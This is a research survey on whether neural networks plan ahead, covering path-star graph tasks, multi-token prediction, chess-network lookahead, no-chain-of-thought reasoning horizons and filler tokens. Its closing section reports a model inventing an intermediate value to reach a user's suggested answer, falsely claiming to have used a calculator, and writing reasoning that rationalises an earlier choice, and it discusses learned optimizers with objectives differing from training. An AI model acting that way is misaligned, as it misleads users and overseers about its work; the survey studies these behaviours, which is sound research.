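Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed such a puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. It uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length meet at a central node. The model receives all the connections in random order, followed by the central node and the last node of one arm. It has to write out that arm, starting from the centre.

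An example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, has three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the nine connections in a jumbled list that begins "9 1, 10 6, 8 2, 2 7", along with the instruction to go from 4 to 7. The right answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so memorising them doesn't help.

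Only the choice of 8 is hard. Node 4 leads to 9, 8 and 5, and nothing about these three nodes shows which is on the path to 7. The simplest method is to start from 7, find that 2 leads to it and 8 leads to 2, and check that 4 leads to 8. Once the model has written 8, it only has to look up where each node leads. The choice of 8 therefore depends on nodes that come later in the answer, and adding a node to each arm makes the search one step longer.

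### How training on correct prefixes teaches a shortcut

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which they predict each token of a training text from the true tokens before it, not from their own earlier predictions. When a model has to predict 2 in the example, it has already received the correct 8, so it can look up the connection "8 2". Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model learns this lookup quickly, and from then on it makes almost no errors on the later nodes and learns nothing from them about tracing a path back from the goal.

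That leaves the first node as the only training signal for the search. Suppose the search takes four steps, and the network could learn any of ten operations at each step. Only one of the $10^4$ combinations gives the right node, and getting three of the four operations right is no better than guessing, so training provides no signal for partial progress. In general, $l$ steps with $|C|$ candidate operations each give $|C|^l$ combinations.

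Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked an arm at random, so they were right about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. Given a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. They did much better when trained to write the arm in reverse, which turns every step into a lookup.

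The shortcut only partly explains the failure. Frydenlund trained small models to predict only the first node, which leaves no later nodes to look up, and every run still failed. But when the input listed each arm's connections together and in order, all the runs with two arms succeeded. The hard part seems to be piecing the arm together from a shuffled list.

A follow-up paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), found several small changes that make the task learnable with teacher forcing. They include hiding some of the answer's tokens during training, mixing arms of different lengths, and naming a random node on the arm as the target instead of the last one. All of them give the model easier versions of the same problem. For example, if the target is 2 instead of 7, the model has to go back only one connection to find 8, and it can then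 extend this method to more distant targets. None of these changes kept working as the graphs grew.

Frydenlund also questions whether the task involves planning, since tracing an arm back from its end requires no choices. That is a reasonable objection to the word "planning", but the task is still useful for measuring lookahead because the network must compute later nodes before it can write the first one.

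### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the training objective. Extra output heads predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden state, and the loss at each position $t$ averages over all $k$ heads:

$$\ell_t = -\frac{\log p_1(x_{t+1}) + \log p_2(x_{t+2}) + \dots + \log p_k(x_{t+k})}{k}$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability that head $m$ gives to the true token $m$ places ahead. With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token training. After training, the model can still write one token at a time using only the first head. DeepSeek used a version of this method to train DeepSeek-V3.

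Ordinary training directly rewards a position for computing information about a later token only if that information also helps predict the next one. Multi-token prediction rewards it directly even when it doesn't. In the example with three arms and $k=2$, the model must predict both 8 and 2 from the position of node 4. Node 2 is easier to learn because it is only one step back from the goal, and node 8 is then one step back from node 2.

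Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token prediction on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million training examples, while accuracy with ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they used. They also showed mathematically that multi-token prediction trains the first layer of a simplified two-layer transformer to attend to the goal and the second to find the node that leads there. An ordinary eight-layer transformer showed the same attention pattern on larger graphs.

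Removing the shortcut doesn't fully explain the improvement. The researchers also tested binary trees, where the path forks at every node, so a model can't find the next node by looking up a single connection. Ordinary models made progress on this task, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a formula holds, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% with seven heads. On Countdown, which asks for a calculation that turns given numbers into a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

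*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction with four heads failed on graphs with five arms of length five, but that training the model to predict the order in which tokens will appear solved them. Huang and colleagues saw backward search in graphs of about this size, so success probably depends on details of the training. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), predicting two tokens helped on harder paths, but the benefit shrank as the graphs grew. It returned on graphs of 300 nodes when the researchers enlarged the hidden state.

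Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found this consistently for several objectives that add predictions of later tokens. One hidden state must then support more predictions, and a small model may lack the capacity for all of them.

### Lookahead in grammar and path finding

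In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared how far ahead similar models plan in different tasks. They compressed hidden states into a small set of codes and counted how often codes occurred together, instead of training probes to predict later tokens.

An autoencoder takes the hidden states of the whole prompt, from every layer but the last, and turns them into one vector. It replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original states from that entry. The number of the entry is the prompt's code, $Z_A$. Another autoencoder assigns a code, $Z_B$, to the final-layer state from which the model later predicts a particular token. The mutual information between the two codes is

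$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose there are two prompt codes and two later codes, all equally common. If each prompt code always occurs with its own later code, knowing one reveals the other, and the mutual information is $\log 2$, or one bit. If all four pairings are equally common, the mutual information is zero. The researchers divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, so the values show how information changes with distance, but their absolute size means little.

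One study trained models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on sentences from an artificial grammar and on a path-finding task. In the grammar, the prompt's code shared the most information with the state that predicts the next token, and about a fifth as much with the state ten tokens later.

In path finding, the models had to connect a fixed start and goal through either two or four intermediate nodes. With two, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than about the first, as expected if the network works backwards from the goal. With four, the information stayed fairly high along the whole path, whereas it declined steadily in the grammar task.

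These results suggest that the same architecture looks further ahead when the task requires it. But the prompt's hidden states also describe the graph, which largely determines the nodes that can appear in the answer. A code might share information with a later node because it captures something about the graph, even if the network hasn't found the path. The researchers didn't alter the states to test whether the output depends on this information.

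#### Correct paths that the model doesn't take

Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For the graphs the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information the prompt's code contained about the correct path that the model didn't write. They divided this by the information about the decoy, so a ratio above 1 means the code contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

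| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The models kept information about the alternative in every case, though it was much less clear on long paths. They could do this without comparing the two correct paths, because both end at the goal and a network that searches backwards from there would find both.

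Multi-token prediction made no consistent difference to the amount of lookahead across these experiments, although it raised accuracy on long paths considerably.

#### Ordinary web text

In the natural language experiment, the researchers measured which earlier computations are informative about the model's upcoming predictions. They trained an eight-layer model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and divided the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. The most recent block and the last layers were the most informative, and most of that block's information was already present at its final position. Earlier blocks still contained some useful information. These results show how far back the useful information lies, but not whether the model looks as far ahead in web text as in path finding.

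### Block stacking in 7-billion-parameter models

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied larger, pretrained language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player moves coloured blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7B to fill in the colours in a plan such as "pick up gray, stack gray on black". On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, the two models got the whole plan right 61% and 63% of the time.

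The researchers then trained probes on 400 problems the models had solved, reserving a fifth of them for testing. At the first step, a probe could predict the colour at the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for a random guess among six colours. Accuracy was higher for nearer steps. The 51% is based on about 80 test problems and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

A more serious problem is that the prompt includes the final arrangement. If the goal has gray on black, the plan may well end by stacking gray on black. A probe could predict that last step from the goal description, even if the model hasn't worked out the earlier steps.

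Men and colleagues also tested whether earlier steps influence later ones. They blocked attention to the colours in all previous steps, then restored it for one step. Restoring only the second step raised the probability of the right colour at the sixth by 0.24, although the most recent steps usually had the largest effect. Men and colleagues conclude from this that the models don't plan greedily, one step at a time. But the second step also records which block has moved, and a greedy model needs that information too. The experiment therefore shows that the models use earlier steps, but not that they chose the sixth step in advance.

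### A chess network that looks two moves past its own

The best causal evidence for lookahead over several steps comes from the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, rather than from a language model. The engine normally combines this network with a search program that explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one token position for each of the 64 squares, and every position can attend to every other.

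The researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Each puzzle has one winning line of play. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Giving up the knight is a mistake unless the rook move follows, so a player who looks ahead has to consider the third move before making the first, counting each player's turn as one move.

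The researchers guessed that the network would store information about the third move at the square the piece leaves (d4) or the square where it lands (h4). To test this, they changed the board slightly, in a way that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then took the hidden state of one square from the run on the altered board and patched it into the run on the original board.

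The information turned out to be mainly at the landing square, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. In layer 10, patching that square lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. For a move that had a probability of 50%, the new probability would be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%$$

By comparison, patching the most influential square in each puzzle, other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

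One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing all 4,095 other weights in the head. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

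Together, these experiments show where the network represents a later move, how that information moves through it, and that it affects the earlier move. The researchers deliberately chose puzzles that probably require lookahead, which made the sample favourable for finding it, and they tested only one line of play per puzzle.

#### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth often had a clear effect, but the seventh seemed close to the limit, and a probe on the trained network could predict it only slightly better than a probe on a random network. How far ahead the network looked depended heavily on the type of puzzle, including whether successive moves landed on the same square.

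Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela switch to the other, so the network can evidently represent more than one continuation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced features in a newer Leela network and found largely separate, parallel pathways for different candidate moves.

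Leela can find the right continuation without playing it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Patching and probes showed the same signs of lookahead as in puzzles that Leela solves, but the last layers favoured safer moves over sacrifices. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

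Chess may favour lookahead more than language does. Leela's network learns to match the moves a search program ranks highest after exploring many continuations, so its training directly rewards the results of looking ahead. Training a language model provides a comparable reward only where the next word depends on something that comes later.

### How many hidden steps a model can learn from answers alone

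*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used the star graph to test how deep a search a model can learn when training rewards only the correct first node. Each model was trained on graphs of a single depth $m$, the number of nodes in an arm after the centre. The example with nodes 4, 8, 2 and 7 has a depth of 3. The paper used a lenient standard, counting a depth as learned if the model did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

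| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's limit helps explain why all of Frydenlund's runs failed when predicting only the first node. The graphs in those runs had a depth of 4, one step more than this transformer could learn.

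Larger models were much better at handling more arms, but only slightly better at handling longer ones. Qwen2.5 7B solved graphs with ten arms at depth 3, which the small transformer couldn't do, yet it failed at depth 4 even with two arms. GPT-5.4 did better than the others, but Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune it, so its depth of 7 may be an underestimate. They used a version from March 2026, and newer models may go deeper.

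The models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly. None of the fine-tuned models got above chance when trained on graphs of depth 6, but the best of them solved some graphs of depth 8 after training only on shallower ones. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the search step by step, the models solved graphs of depth 20 after just 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs searched at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass, with almost no errors.

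The main obstacle is discovering the method, not a lack of layers. In principle, a transformer can follow more than one connection per layer. If one layer has linked 8 to 2 and 2 to 7, the next can link 8 directly to 7, and the layer after that can double the distance again. Frydenlund proved that the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically with the arm's length.

### What small models can tell us about large ones

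In a small model, researchers can control all the training data and count the steps each answer requires, so they can show that next-token training can produce lookahead and identify conditions under which it doesn't. Some of these findings carry over to larger models. For example, the fine-tuned language models learned star graphs in the same two stages as the small transformer. They first named any neighbour of the central node, and only later, if at all, found the right one.

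The depth limits are harder to apply to models trained on ordinary text, because Xu and colleagues deliberately trained each model on a single depth, with no easier cases to learn from. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so it is closer to the mixed training that allowed small transformers to search 15 steps ahead. A large model might therefore learn deeper searches from general training than from fine-tuning on a single depth.

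Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that teacher forcing could also harm story writing. An author may need to choose a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but a model in training can predict the resolution from the backstory it has already read. They acknowledge that this is hard to test. Frydenlund's results suggest that a complete failure is less likely, because stories vary in length and structure and probably contain many partial versions of the problem.

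Large models may also need less lookahead in prose than these tasks require. The labels in a star graph mean nothing, so a model has to trace the connections, whereas in prose it can often rely on familiar phrases and associations.

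## Frontier models answering without written reasoning

Path-finding experiments show how many hidden steps a model can learn when it trains on one narrow task. To test large, general-purpose models, researchers ask them questions and require an immediate answer, with no chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). The model must then do any reasoning in the computation before its first word.

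These tests measure how many steps of computation a model can do without writing them out, not how far ahead in the text it plans. To name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. Like the question about Dallas and Austin, this takes two steps but no lookahead. The results still matter for planning because a model can't decide something before its first word if doing so takes more hidden steps than it can carry out.

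### How long a problem a model can solve at once

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, collected 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. He told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to give only the number, and began its reply with "Answer:" so that it would not write out any reasoning first. It got 45% right, compared with 91% when it could write out its reasoning.

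He also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American high-school competition. The model solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes when each was repeated five times in the prompt, which helps slightly. It correctly found that there are 105 ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but not that there are 8 three-digit palindromes divisible by 11.

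A time horizon summarises such results in one number. Researchers fit a curve to a model's success rate $p$ on problems that take people a time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

The horizon $h$ is the problem length, measured in time, at which the model succeeds on half of problems, and $s$ measures how quickly its success rate falls as problems get longer.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) applies this method to 31 sets of short-answer problems, from arithmetic to chess puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. The later GPT-6 Astra did too well for the method to work properly. It scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and its fitted horizon was 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit.

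The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would solve none of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and they cite the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Other assumptions about the imaginary problems gave typical values from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

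The fitted curve is very flat ($s = 0.55$). It predicts 80% success on problems that take people a minute and a half, and 20% on those that take four hours. A horizon of 19 minutes therefore doesn't mean that the model reliably solves 15-minute problems.

Astra's progress also varied widely between tasks. The table gives the percentage of answers each model got right.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
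|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Inferring rules from coloured grids (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle like Sudoku | 3% | 15% |

Astra gained little on Sudoku and KenKen, which usually require a series of deductions that each depend on earlier ones. Its horizon was 24 minutes on competition mathematics but 15 seconds on KenKen. The median across the 16 sets that gave a usable horizon was two to three minutes. That figure leaves out every task Astra had nearly mastered, so it is probably too low as an overall estimate.

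The researchers' central estimate is still far above the earlier trend of roughly one doubling a year. Horizons rose from 3 minutes to 19 within months, which is more than two and a half doublings. Earlier in 2026, they had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Other developers publish less. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives no figures and says only that the model's horizon in mathematics is much longer with written reasoning than without it.

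### Linking facts without writing the middle one

Questions that link several facts give a more direct count of steps, provided the model can't skip any. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear in the same texts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded questions whose answer might have appeared in training alongside the first person or thing named in the question.

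Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, made such pairs unlikely by linking unrelated facts through a number. For example, he asked models on what day of the month the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in "1900 + (atomic number of Iodine)" was born. Hardly any text would connect iodine with that birthday. He also chose question types where always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

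| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance with four facts. The Gemini figures are less certain, because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

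Models combine facts much more easily when they can look up each one independently. When asked to add two numbers they had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they were right only 7% and 36% of the time. The element is usually easy to recall from its atomic number, but the model can't look it up until it has the sum.

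The difficulty comes partly from recalling facts from the model's weights, as well as from the number of steps. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 linked two or three facts perfectly and linked four facts correctly more than 75% of the time. A transformer may store a fact in layers that the computation has already passed by the time it identifies which fact to look up. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues that supports this explanation. Copying a hidden state from a late layer back into an early one gave the model another chance at the second lookup and corrected up to 66% of wrong answers.

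Using invented facts ensures that a model has not already memorised the pair. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to link two invented facts but could sometimes link an invented fact to a real one. This shows that the models can do two-step reasoning, though facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be harder to use than facts seen in many texts.

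The ability also seems to require a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years. Every model was nearly perfect when the question took one lookup. When the model had to go through another person first, most scored close to chance, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy. Their advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

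#### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani (2026) wrote new questions because he suspected that Astra's results came from having seen the test problems in training. To answer one, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then lengthened the question by describing Belgrade instead of naming it.

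| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it shows how consistently the model answers that question, not how well it does on questions of that length. Subramani wrote only 24 prompts. He estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The steps also vary in difficulty. Replacing the Danube with a description made little difference, perhaps because Ulm and the Danube are closely associated.

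Subramani no longer strongly suspects that Astra had seen the problems. He describes Astra as a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before writing a token. He hypothesizes that looping is especially good for hidden multi-step reasoning because it would let the model return to layers that store facts, much as the experiment by Biran and colleagues did artificially. Looping could also explain a large gain from a modest increase in depth, given OpenAI's statement that its models are within a factor of two of GPT-4. But Subramani didn't test this explanation, and by his account OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, not to looping.

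### Why meaningless tokens can help

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can also improve a model's immediate answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them to do as well on certain tasks as it does with written reasoning. The transformer needed special training to do this, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions.

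More recent models benefit without any such training. Opus 4.5's score on Greenblatt's mathematics problems rose from 45% to 51% when he added the numbers 1 to 300 after each problem, and also when he repeated the problem five times. Dots and meaningless Latin worked about equally well. When he told the model to expect filler but left it out, the score was 46%, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable benefit. GPT-6 Astra gained 12 percentage points in competition mathematics from 500 filler numbers.

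Filler tokens give the model extra forward passes to work on the question, but they don't lengthen the longest possible chain of dependent steps. Suppose a model has 60 layers and receives 100 filler tokens. The filler adds $100 \times 60 = 6{,}000$ layer computations, but information still moves only upwards through the layers, so no chain can include more than 60 of these computations. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning instead, each token can depend on the result of the previous pass, so a chain can include all 6,000.

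Filler can nevertheless help with questions that need several steps in order. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Greenblatt's three-fact questions from 18% to 34%. The steps must still fit within the network's depth, but with more positions the model can attempt several lookups at once, or the same one more than once. Repeating the question also helps because the model processes the opening words of the first copy without access to the rest of the question, but can use the whole question when it processes the second copy.

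Brauer and colleagues studied what happens at the filler positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models received a chain of equations such as $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$ and had to compute $3da - 79$. This requires finding that $da$ is 81 and then that the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%. Placing the filler *before* the question didn't help on any task, as expected if the model uses those positions to work on the question.

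When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the logit lens showed the first fact mainly at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

The researchers tested whether the model used this information by taking pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the stored keys and values at the filler positions for one question with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore contribute to the answer, though the model can still get information directly from the question.

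In the equation task, the intermediate results appeared in the same order through the layers with or without filler, but with filler they were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the parallel account, although the comparison covers only one task. Anthropic likewise concludes that any computation Mythos Preview does over filler must be "almost strictly parallel".

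Not every model benefits from filler, and too much of it can lower scores. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on one of Brauer and colleagues' tasks but not on addition. In Astra, ten filler numbers lowered the score on one task by 14 points.

### Other ways to get the right answer

When a model solves a problem that takes a person many steps, it may be remembering the answer instead of taking those steps. On several well-known sets of competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without written reasoning, and its success was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of memorisation, so he built his own set. Success on the new set did fall with difficulty, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen very similar problems.

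A model can also replace a long calculation with a parallel estimate. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add the numbers from six facts at once, its answer was within 10 of the correct sum 75% of the time, although half the sums were above 288. An estimate that close is often enough to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. Similarly, a strong chess player may recognise a winning move from familiar patterns without calculating what follows.

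Human working time is therefore a poor measure of hidden steps. Subramani notes that someone who knew the facts could take less than two minutes to answer the linked questions that Astra gets wrong, far below its estimated horizon. A person may spend most of a half-hour problem doing arithmetic or finding a suitable method, while a network may do the arithmetic in parallel and recall the method. Path-finding tasks exclude most such shortcuts, and Xu and colleagues found much tighter limits on those tasks, though they tested older models.

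The tests also specify what the model has to compute, whereas to plan a paragraph, it would have to choose an ending itself and then find words that lead there. A model that can link five facts when asked may have enough depth for some of that work, but its score doesn't show that it does any such planning when it writes.

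## Whether the lookahead amounts to pursuing a goal

Researchers disagree about what they can infer about a model from a word it has planned. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku works backwards from goals, and that models use representations of goals "to select for goal-maximizing behavior". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can't plan by themselves. The two groups mean different things by planning, so it helps to start with a stricter idea of what pursuing a goal involves.

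### Search by an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. Under this definition, a chess program is an optimizer if it lists the legal moves, scores the position after each one and plays the highest-scoring move.

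The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Similarly, training searches for weights that predict text well, and the resulting network may contain only rules that happened to work. If the network itself runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Its objective can differ from the training objective. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might learn to seek red objects instead.

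A model can plan a word without meeting this definition. In Haiku, features for a rhyme sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the "rabbit" features then made "like" more probable. Each step could be a learned association, which wouldn't require the network to score a line ending in "rabbit" or compare it with one ending in "habit".

Hubinger and colleagues also explain when training should favour search over such associations. In their toy model, training chooses the amount of search $x$ that the network performs in each situation:

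$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

Search provides more optimization than ready-made rules when situations are too varied for training to prepare a rule for each. Suppose training can apply 1,000 bits of optimization in total, where one bit halves the number of remaining options, and building a network that can do 5 bits of search takes 200 of them. If 10 situations each need their own policy, rules provide $1000/10 = 100$ bits in each, while the remaining 800 bits plus search provide $800/10 + 5 = 85$. With 100 situations, rules provide 10 bits in each and the combination provides 13. Choosing between "a" and "an" hardly requires search, and common rhyme sounds may not either.

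Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether search is necessary for a system to have a coherent objective, or sufficient. Evidence that falls short of a full search is therefore still relevant. Five questions help to separate a goal from a collection of associations:

- Does the network compare several options?
- Does it choose an option because of what that option leads to?
- Does it revise a plan that goes wrong?
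- Does one mechanism serve many tasks?
- Does the plan reach beyond the current sentence?

There is reasonable evidence that networks hold several options at once. Haiku did so at the line break, and small models kept information about correct paths that they didn't take. It is harder to show that networks choose an option because of what it leads to.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

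The best case for goal-first reasoning in a language model comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but the prompt said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

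In the attribution graph for this step, the suggested answer, 4, and the 5 in the multiplication activated features for dividing by 5, which led to features for 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new number.

Haiku didn't do this when it could solve the problem. Asked for a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, it worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. In another example with the difficult cosine, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. That graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and Haiku had apparently guessed the number.

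The intermediate number in the cosine problem depended on the result it had to produce. This is closer to choosing a step for its consequences than the link between "rabbit" and "like", which might reflect only that animals often appear in comparisons. But dividing 4 by 5 gives the required number directly, so the network didn't need to try several numbers and compare the results. The prompt also supplied the target. A model that has read many correct equations might fill the gap in "5 × __ = 4" in the same way, without any general tendency to steer towards chosen outcomes.

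Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because attribution graphs don't trace the causes of attention. They also called the example somewhat artificial and had a clear guess about the mechanism before they looked.

Other experiments suggest that some decisions precede the reasoning that appears to justify them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model along the probe's direction reversed its behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning then often rationalised the new choice.

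Whether a tool is useful may depend largely on the kind of request, so an early decision to use one need not involve much planning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used puzzles without such clues, in which each possible answer appeared once in the description, in the same role and at a random place. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified the model's eventual answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance. A different probe might have done better, but this result gives no sign that the model had settled on an answer before it began to reason.

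### Whether later layers correct a bad plan

A system that pursues a goal should detect when its plan no longer serves that goal. Jacopin argues that small transformers don't. He calls this pattern prolepsis, in which a network commits to an answer early, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer reverses it even if the answer is wrong.

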